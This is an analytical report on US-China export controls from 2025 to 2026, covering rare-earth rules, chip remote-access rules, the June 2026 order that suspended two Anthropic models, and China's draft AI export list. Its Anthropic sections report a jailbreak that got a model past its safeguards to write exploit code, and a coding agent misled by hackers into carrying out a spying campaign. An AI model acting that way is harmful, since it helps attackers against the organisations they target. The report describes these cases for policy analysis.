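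On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods. China responded two days later with the same tariff on American goods and a new mineral control, which required licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. From then on, both governments treated their technology controls as part of the wider trade dispute.

Cui Fan, a trade economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, gives the fullest Chinese account of the following months in an essay that appears in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. Cui advises the commerce ministry and argues its case, but dates each step. On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, the two governments announced that they would cancel most of the new tariffs and that China would suspend or cancel its other countermeasures. The next day, the Commerce Department warned companies that using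 Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would break American export rules. It soon softened the wording of its press release but left the guidance unchanged.

Washington then blocked three shipments of ethane, told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers, and paused licences for sales to China's state aircraft maker. Cui cites foreign press reports that these steps were meant to punish China for being slow to resume rare-earth exports. They are the clearest American replies to a Chinese restriction in the period.

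After a call between the two presidents, negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed to ease controls on both sides. Cui thinks this was probably the first time the United States had made concessions on export controls in talks with China, after long insisting that such controls were security matters and not negotiable.

### The exchange of September and October 2025

Cui believes that between July and August Beijing stopped hoping America would loosen its controls. Part of the reason was a proposal from John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, for a "rolling technical threshold". It would let American companies sell China chips only slightly better than the best China could make itself, and would keep China's total computing power below 10% of America's. The proposal fitted the suspicion that Washington wanted to keep China dependent, though it was not government policy.

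Talks in Madrid on 14 and 15 September produced an outline agreement on the video app TikTok. They took place amid a series of new restrictions:

| Date (2025) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Adds 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List, 13 of them in the chip industry | |
| 13 September | | Opens an anti-dumping case on American analog chips and an inquiry into US chip policy |
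| 16 September | Lists another 11 Chinese entities | |
| 25 September | | Puts three American entities under export controls and three on the unreliable entity list |
| 29 September | Issues the affiliates rule | |
| 8 October | Lists more Chinese entities | |
| 9 October | | Issues the rare-earth package |

The affiliates rule was by far the largest of the American steps. Any company at least half owned by listed entities now faced the same restrictions as its owners, and BIS added the owners' stakes together. If one listed company owned 30% of a chip designer and another owned 25%, the rule covered the designer even though neither owner controlled it. Cui estimates that the number of restricted Chinese entities rose from just over 1,100 to many thousands.

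Washington saw the affiliates rule as a repair, because it stopped listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. Beijing saw it differently. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly told the Chinese side in Madrid that the United States would keep its existing technology restrictions but add no new ones. If so, the rule broke a two-week-old promise, either deliberately or because one department did not know what another had offered. China's commerce ministry condemned the rule about an hour after its release and said it would take "necessary measures".

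Those measures came ten days later, on 9 October, the first working day after China's National Day holiday, which accounted for part of the delay. The ministry issued seven announcements covering rare earths, the equipment and technology for processing them, lithium batteries, graphite and superhard materials. It also put 14 foreign entities on the unreliable entity list, including TechInsights, the firm that had found the foreign components in Huawei's chip.

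China had prepared the measures well in advance, since they were too extensive to write over a holiday. The legal basis for the most far-reaching announcement dated from October 2024, and many of the rare-earth technologies had been on a restricted list since 2023. China probably introduced the measures when it did because of the affiliates rule. The ministry said it acted because foreign companies had been passing Chinese rare earths on to military users, but that reason could have applied in any month and does not explain the timing.

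American officials said the package had come "out of the blue". On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and controls on critical software. Neither took effect, because the truce reached in Busan at the end of the month suspended most of the measures both sides had just announced.

### How closely the Chinese rules follow the American ones

The announcement that caused most alarm, No. 61, claimed authority over trade between foreign countries. A German company would have needed a licence from Beijing to sell certain magnets to a customer in South Korea if the magnets contained Chinese rare earths. Geopolitechs matches its main provisions with sections of the American regulations:

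| | United States | China, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum content** | Foreign goods with more than 25% controlled American content by value; 10% for a few destinations; no minimum for some goods | Listed foreign goods with 0.1% or more listed Chinese rare-earth content by value |
| **Foreign direct product** | Foreign goods made with specified American technology, software or factory equipment | Foreign goods made with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or making magnets |
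| **Goods of national origin** | All American goods, wherever they are | Listed Chinese rare-earth goods, wherever they are |
| **Ownership** | Companies at least 50% owned by listed entities | Subsidiaries and branches at least 50% owned by listed entities |
| **Help from nationals** | Americans need a licence to support advanced Chinese chipmaking | Chinese citizens and companies need a licence to support foreign rare-earth processing |

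Under its rules, China would also deny export licences for foreign military users by default, and review applications case by case for rare earths used in advanced chips, defined as logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with at least 256 layers. The 2022 American rules had used nearly the same limit for logic chips but a lower one for memory, at 128 layers.

The two systems seem to differ most in their value thresholds. Under the Chinese rule, a $1,000 magnet made in Japan would require a licence if it contained $1 of listed Chinese material. Under the ordinary American rule, it would require one only if it contained more than $250 of controlled American content. Rare earths are often a minor ingredient, so a 25% threshold would have missed most of the products China wanted to reach. The United States had removed the minimum for some chipmaking machines for a similar reason.

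Cui argues from such parallels that China reciprocated rather than escalated. He adds that the Chinese regulations apply abroad only to goods the ministry chooses, and that the rare-earth rule did not single out one country. He quotes Paul Triolo, an American technology policy specialist, who agrees that the United States had taken most of these steps years before. American law has had some form of foreign direct product rule since 1959.

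The argument is sound about the form of the rules but weaker about how widely they apply. The American foreign direct product rules usually apply only to certain destinations or customers. China's rule covered sales by any foreign company to any other country, which made it both even-handed and broader than the American rules. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, was reportedly lobbying the Dutch and American governments for help, although it had no part in the affiliates rule. Whether the package counts as escalation also depends on which event one starts from. Cui begins with the American listings of September, while an American official could begin with the rare-earth licences of April.

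Copying can make a spiral worse even when neither side goes further than the other. After Washington showed that a state could regulate foreign factories because they used its technology, Beijing could adopt the method without inventing or defending it. The United States could not easily object to the principle without calling its own rules into question.

### Narrower Chinese replies in 2026

Washington and Beijing kept restricting each other's companies during the truce. On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon expanded its list of companies that it says support China's military. Two weeks later, China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson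 said the ban was a response to the Pentagon's list. China's finance ministry also banned government purchases from 46 American companies.

Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* judges the effect on China's magnet exports largely symbolic, but expects delays and higher costs for American rare-earth projects. The choice of targets matters more than the volume of trade because Washington had invested in both rare-earth companies to reduce its dependence on China. Beijing was using its current control over supply to slow the development of an alternative.

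China gave another explicit reply on 5 August. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), the commerce ministry cited a series of American restrictions on Chinese telecoms, routers, drones and other equipment. It tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and banned dealings with six American entities. The measures did not cover minerals, and the ministry called them "overall restrained". Chinese officials were by now much readier to name the American act they were answering than they had been in 2023. They also seem to have chosen replies that would not end the truce.

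### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed the largest remaining gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced American chips, but before the rule it could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. That decision made sense when customers rented ordinary servers, but by 2026 it also applied to the advanced chips that the controls restricted.

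BIS applied the new licence requirement to the chips themselves, based on how the data centre will use them, rather than simply declaring that renting is an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, the change of use also requires a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the usual minimum-content exemption does not apply, so an American chip remains covered after someone builds it into a foreign server.

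"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of TPP. Nvidia's published specification for the main version of its H100 chip gives about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, leaving aside a shortcut that skips zeros. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, reaches the threshold at 334 chips. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed (a plausible rate for training), would need just over five years to perform 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers. A company could therefore train smaller models or serve many users below the threshold, but it could not quickly complete a training run of that size.

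BIS counts data centres together towards the limit if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and balance work as a single system. If two data centres each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese developer, each provides about 7.9 million units. They need a licence if they are linked, because together they provide 15.8 million units, but neither needs one if they are separate. Operators therefore have a reason to keep Chinese customers' computing in separate systems, much as the earlier thresholds gave Nvidia a reason to slow its chips.

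A customer's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese even if it signs and pays in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security already used this test for chip shipments, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the move to cover remote use "a logical extension of existing controls". Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold had 90 days to obtain a licence. Officials review applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

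The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in America are exempt in these five countries if their suppliers file reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

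Finally, the rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS announced it would do so. This also removed the special control on model weights, but BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The November rule was therefore a repair to existing controls that officials had been preparing for months. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported in August that industry might see a version as early as September. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Domestic politics may have affected the timing. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote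 Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. None of these sources identifies a Chinese restriction as the trigger.

China objected within a day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry as saying that the rule went against understandings between the two sides. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect but left the chip dispute unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Yet on 24 November, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by two months. A Chinese researcher quoted by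 Global Times called this a sign of goodwill.

### Counting the steps by kind

The main rules and licence requirements on chips, chipmaking and the minerals discussed above come to 15 steps, counting each package of measures a government issued together as one. The count leaves out tariffs, guidance, suspensions and listings of individual companies. A rule that closed a loophole counts as a repair even if it took months to plan, and a measure used in response counts as a reply even if it was prepared earlier.

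| Date | Step | Kind | Delay, if a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US: chips and chipmaking equipment | Planned | |
| July 2023 | China: gallium and germanium licences | Probable reply | 9 months |
| October 2023 | US: revised chip limits | Repair | |
| October 2023 | China: graphite licences | Probable reply | 3 days |
| December 2023 | China: rare-earth processing technology | Planned | |
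| December 2024 | US: memory and more equipment | Repair | |
| December 2024 | China: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Reply | 1 day |
| January 2025 | US: AI Diffusion Rule | Planned | |
| January 2025 | US: checks by chip factories | Repair | |
| April 2025 | China: rare-earth licences | Reply, to tariffs | 2 days |
| April 2025 | US: licences for Nvidia's H20, designed to fit under earlier limits | Repair | |
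| May 2025 | US: chip-design software and other goods | Reply | About 7 weeks |
| September 2025 | US: affiliates rule | Repair | |
| October 2025 | China: rare-earth package | Reply | 10 days |
| November 2026 | US: remote access | Repair | |

Of the 15 steps, six were replies, six were repairs and three were planned moves. Six of the nine American steps were repairs and only one was a reply, whereas five of the six Chinese steps were replies.

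Some of these labels are disputable. If China planned its two controls of 2023, as its officials implied, the totals become four replies, six repairs and five planned moves. The American rule of December 2024 could also count as planned, since it extended controls to a new product, high-bandwidth memory. Including the company listings would add at least two Chinese replies, in September 2025 and June 2026. None of these changes would reverse the contrast between the two countries.

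In terms of Richardson's equation, China's response strength appears to be higher than America's. But the American controls also grew for reasons that had little to do with China's actions. Companies designed chips that fell below the threshold, customers rented chips abroad when shipments were banned, and smuggling gave officials further gaps to close. Each restriction made the next more likely, which fits the definition of a self-reinforcing process, but the pressure came from buyers and sellers getting around the rules, so the process could have continued even if China had never restricted minerals.

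The two processes also reinforce each other. Three of China's five replies, those of October 2023, December 2024 and October 2025, followed American repairs. An official in Washington may see closing a loophole as maintaining a policy that Beijing already knows about, but for Chinese companies that relied on the loophole, it is a new loss of supply. The November 2026 rule, another large repair, is a useful test of this pattern. China's first concrete step on minerals afterwards was to extend a suspension.

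## How American companies and officials limit access to the strongest models

In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for every user in the world. This was a quicker method than the export control on model weights, which officials never enforced and abolished that November. American companies also withhold models and methods voluntarily, sometimes to prevent misuse and sometimes to exclude China.

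### Why weights are harder to control than chips

Unlike AI chips, which are made in a few factories and have to be carried across borders, a model's weights are a file that can be copied without removing the original. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) discuss in *Sovereign by necessity?*, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the whole model abroad in under 40 minutes, without it passing through customs.

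Whoever receives the file still needs chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size would need at least 35 of them just to hold the weights. Chip controls therefore limit how widely someone can use a stolen model, but 35 chips are few enough to smuggle.

How easily a government or company can withdraw a model depends on how its developer distributes it. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the owner's servers and users send requests over the internet. The owner can refuse requests at any time and add safeguards after release.

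Nobody can limit access to a model once its weights are public. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the weights, but copies kept spreading. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Foreign customers have more to fear when they rely on a hosted American model than when they rely on American chips. They can lose access to the model in an evening, whereas chips bought before a ban can be used until they wear out.

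### The rule on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to the American control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would need a licence to send such weights to most countries, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes a presumption that applications would be denied. The rule did not cover open-weight models, and a licence requirement could not have retrieved copies of them.

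Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that an exception covered companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries, but not if they sent weights to countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also required allied companies to store the weights in facilities that met set security standards.

A foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad on chips that American export rules covered. An Indian company that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in India would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a branch in Dubai, even if no American had worked on the model. The control also covered fine-tuned and compressed versions. BIS warned cloud companies that helping a customer outside the allied group train such a model carried a substantial risk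 that the weights would end up somewhere that required a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security required licences because it feared that strong models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. Almost anyone could pose these dangers, but the licence requirement sorted users by country. Governments outside the allied group could reasonably conclude that Washington meant to decide which models ran in their countries, including some that their own companies had trained.

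Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in its opinion *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

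Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions that BIS finally removed on 19 November 2026. The control probably did little to keep weights from China, because American companies already had strong commercial reasons not to share their best closed models' weights. But foreign customers saw how far American policy could shift within four months of a rule's publication.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

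On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

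After the government learned of the report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the department gave the company 90 minutes.

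The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Rhodium Group therefore fairly described the event as both a company shutoff and an export control shutdown. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models were unaffected.

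Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

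Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including its own small, older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese hackers could already get at home what the order denied them. But Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and the government had not published its evidence. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for that evidence. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the licence requirement lifted.

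Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, in a second letter that let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also exempted those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, which had requested the limited release but not ordered it.

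A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to let government testers examine future models and their safeguards before release, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research.

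The security argument for the order is that officials needed to act quickly. If a public model can help attackers break into power grids or banks, attackers can keep using it while officials debate, and officials can restore access later. But many of the people who lost Mythos were using it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, concluded that the shutdown had hurt cyber defenders.

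Losing a three-day-old model for less than three weeks did most customers little harm, but it had a larger effect on their expectations. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in England, argue that the order demonstrated a risk of dependence that had been theoretical, since businesses and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no remedy in their contracts. European officials complained of depending on decisions in Washington. Copeland's argument about expected trade applies here even though the cutoff was brief and did not single out any country.

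Amazon's discovery reportedly triggered the order, which was not a reply to China. American politics may also have contributed. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking ability. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. Nobody has proved this, but the possibility gives foreign customers another reason to worry, because they could lose a service over a dispute that doesn't involve them.

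### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. This rule is why the June order could apply to Anthropic's own staff.

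Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling, of which the model's weights fit the law best. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company needed to fix the safeguards.

The government could instead have been controlling the model's dangerous answers. If an American engineer explains by telephone how to build a controlled device, the explanation can be an export. A model's working instructions for a cyberattack might count too, though harmless answers such as recipes would not. This theory justifies blocking the dangerous answers, but it justifies blocking the whole model only if the filters cannot stop them. The dispute over how serious the jailbreak was therefore affected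 whether the order was legal as well as whether it was wise.

Under the broadest reading, any use of the running model by a foreigner is an export, whatever the person asks. Anthropic's description of the order suggests this reading, and Mayer Brown interprets the letter the same way. This reading contradicts BIS's old position that remote use of software on American servers or of rented computing power is not an export, as long as foreign users do not receive the code or any controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over such use, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not yet have it.

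According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department relied on two legal grounds. One was its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing this. But it found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner. It also notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

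The form of the order was less unusual, since the department often sends companies private "is informed" letters that impose a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. It has used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and public rules have often followed. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June letter, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

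The November 2026 chip rule did not write the broad theory into the regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes BIS's older position on remote use as narrowed but not entirely overturned. Foreign customers therefore have no published threshold for judging the risk of another cutoff. Even a strict threshold would be easier to plan around than a letter that can arrive without warning.

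### What companies withhold by choice

Mythos remained restricted after the June order was lifted because Anthropic had its own reasons for limiting access. In April 2026 the company had given Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, to only a handful of organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for a wider release. When the company made Fable 5.1 generally available in September, it still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

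Such restrictions prevent misuse only if attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models whose safeguards they had turned off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, in a test with 41 recent vulnerabilities in a widely used piece of browser software, the best closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Withholding the best models therefore still limited what attackers could do that summer, but it could not prevent automated hacking altogether.

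Defenders outside the chosen group also lack access, and they depend on a company to decide who deserves it. Governments can influence that decision. Semafor reported that American officials had objected to Anthropic sharing Mythos with a partner they considered too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. A programme meant to prevent misuse by anyone thus became partly a way to keep technology from a rival.

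Anthropic lets the general public use Fable 5 but restricts what they can do with it. Some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry go to a weaker model. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that some requests related to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, are also redirected. The distillation filter protects Anthropic's lead over both Chinese and American competitors.

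Regional bans target a rival more directly. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from using its models in July 2024, although Microsoft kept offering some business customers there access to them. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it does not sell, including China. The ban applies wherever such a company operates. Later that month the US government adopted a similar ownership test in its affiliates rule.

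Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use its models to help China's military or to train competing ones. That same September, it detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive tests, and the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The case supports Anthropic's fear, but it also shows a weakness of regional bans, which exclude law-abiding companies that report their true ownership more easily than they exclude spies. The group got access even though Anthropic did not sell to China.

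One way to tell limits on a rival from limits on misuse is to imagine two customers, an American criminal hacker and a law-abiding company in Singapore with a Chinese owner, and to ask what each limit would do to them by itself:

| Limit | American hacker | Chinese-owned company in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091, if enforced | Unaffected inside the United States | Needs a licence to receive the weights |
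| June 2026 order, as written | Unaffected | Needs a licence |
| June 2026 shutdown, in practice | Loses access | Loses access |
| Vetting for Mythos | Excluded | Excluded unless approved |
| Fable 5's filters | Loses some functions | Loses some functions |
| Ownership ban | Unaffected | Excluded |

Vetting and filters are meant to prevent misuse, so they treat the two customers much alike. The ownership ban affects only the company, regardless of how it plans to use the model. The June order was poorly suited both to preventing misuse and to targeting China. Officials justified it by the danger of misuse, yet it would have left the American hacker free to continue, and a measure aimed at China would not have needed to include Canadians. The Commerce Department probably used the power it had, since export law lets it restrict foreigners but not Americans.

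Chinese observers should therefore draw different conclusions from each of these limits. In the trust example, if friendly and hostile suppliers would impose a restriction equally often, it leaves the estimate of trust unchanged. Careful vetting of who can use a dangerous model comes close to that case. An ownership ban is stronger evidence of hostility because it excludes companies for being Chinese. Anthropic's ban is a private company's decision, but the company has also campaigned publicly for strict chip controls on China, so an official in Beijing may see little difference between its policy and Washington's.

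Companies also publish less about how they build their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, training data, computing power or methods, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying publication of some generative AI research by six months. Withholding research can serve security, because a published method could help a hostile state catch up and, like published weights, can't be recalled. But it also keeps outside researchers from checking safety claims, and it affects American universities and rival American companies as much as Chinese laboratories. Even if China had no AI industry, companies would have a reason to withhold research from their domestic competitors.

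## China's draft controls on exporting its own AI technology

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controls on exports of its own AI technology, including the country's largest models. Its earlier controls had relied mainly on minerals that other countries depend on China to supply. China lacks that leverage with models because American developers sell stronger ones. A licensing rule for models would therefore put less pressure on Washington than the rare-earth rules did. It could matter more to companies elsewhere that build products on Chinese open-weight models.

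### A draft list and a duty already in force

The commerce ministry's *Announcement No. 48* (2026), issued jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposes additions to China's list of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. It also requires companies to begin registering exports of those same technologies immediately.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export control list: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that nobody may export a prohibited technology and that exporting a restricted one requires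 a licence. Companies can freely export anything not on the list, though they have to register the contract.

The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries had not published a final list by 5 December. That is not a long wait by past standards. The ministries took almost a year to turn the December 2022 draft into the December 2023 list, and more than six months to finish the next revision in July 2025.

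The registration duty began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised list takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of one of the 40 technologies to someone abroad or licenses it for use there. The duty also covers exports already under way and cases where a foreign owner takes control of the technology or of the company that holds it. The ministry can add other cases by notice. On the form, the company must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

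The announcement gives no grounds for refusing a registration, so for now companies have to tell the government about their exports but do not need its permission. According to CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026), the ministry wants to gauge demand for such exports and guard against possible risks. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), expects the registration requirement to affect investments and company sales as well as ordinary technology deals.

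### What earlier versions of the list covered

China has had the list since 2001, and not every entry has concerned advanced technology. China Daily reports that the July 2025 revision removed an entry on traditional Chinese architecture.

AI became prominent on the list in August 2020, when the ministries added 23 entries, including speech synthesis, voice-controlled interfaces and technology for recommending content to individual users. President Trump had just ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, whose main asset was its recommendation algorithm. ByteDance now needed a Chinese licence to hand the algorithm over, which gave Beijing a veto over the sale.

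The December 2023 version of China's export-control catalogue removed 34 entries and added four. Its most important changes concerned rare-earth processing, and it kept the AI entries from 2020. Those entries require a licence to export AI for particular functions, such as recommending videos. The 2026 draft would cover general-purpose models based on their size or rank, and would ban some AI exports outright.

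### Which models and agents the draft would cover

Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfeng Chuang, sets out the thresholds. A large model's core technology would be restricted if the model meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations, the figure in the abandoned American rule on closed weights.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights.
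- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% above the second threshold, so it qualifies regardless of its rank or training compute. Rong puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above the same threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten models, which is enough for it to qualify.

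The parameter test probably catches Chinese models that the compute test would miss. Many of these models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, or piece of text, which makes them cheaper to train. Moonshot's older Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them at a time, and it learned from 15.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

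6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 3% of the compute threshold. A model with three times as many active parameters, trained on twice as much text, would still reach less than a fifth of it. American controls make computing power scarce in China, so a list based on compute alone might have left out most of the country's best models.

Under the top-ten test, a model's status depends on what other developers release. If a Chinese model ranks ninth and American companies then release two better ones, it drops out of the top ten. Developers also cannot be sure of a model's rank before they finish it, and the result may depend on which ranking officials use. The test does have an advantage for the government, because it never goes out of date as a fixed number would.

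The draft would also restrict models according to their training data. It would ban exports of models trained on "core data", which Chinese law defines as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, would need a licence. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), a post by a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, explains that these rules apply to models of any size. A small model trained on secret power-grid data could therefore be banned from export, even though a far larger general-purpose model would need only a licence.

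For agents, Rong describes three abilities, any one of which would be enough to require a licence:

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of 20 or more steps | 80% accuracy in dividing the task; 90% success on each step |
| Teamwork | Runs 60 or more agents at once | Takes at most twice as long as a single agent; 85% consistency |
| Using tools | Works with 200 or more outside tools | 90% accuracy in choosing a tool; 90% success when combining three or more |

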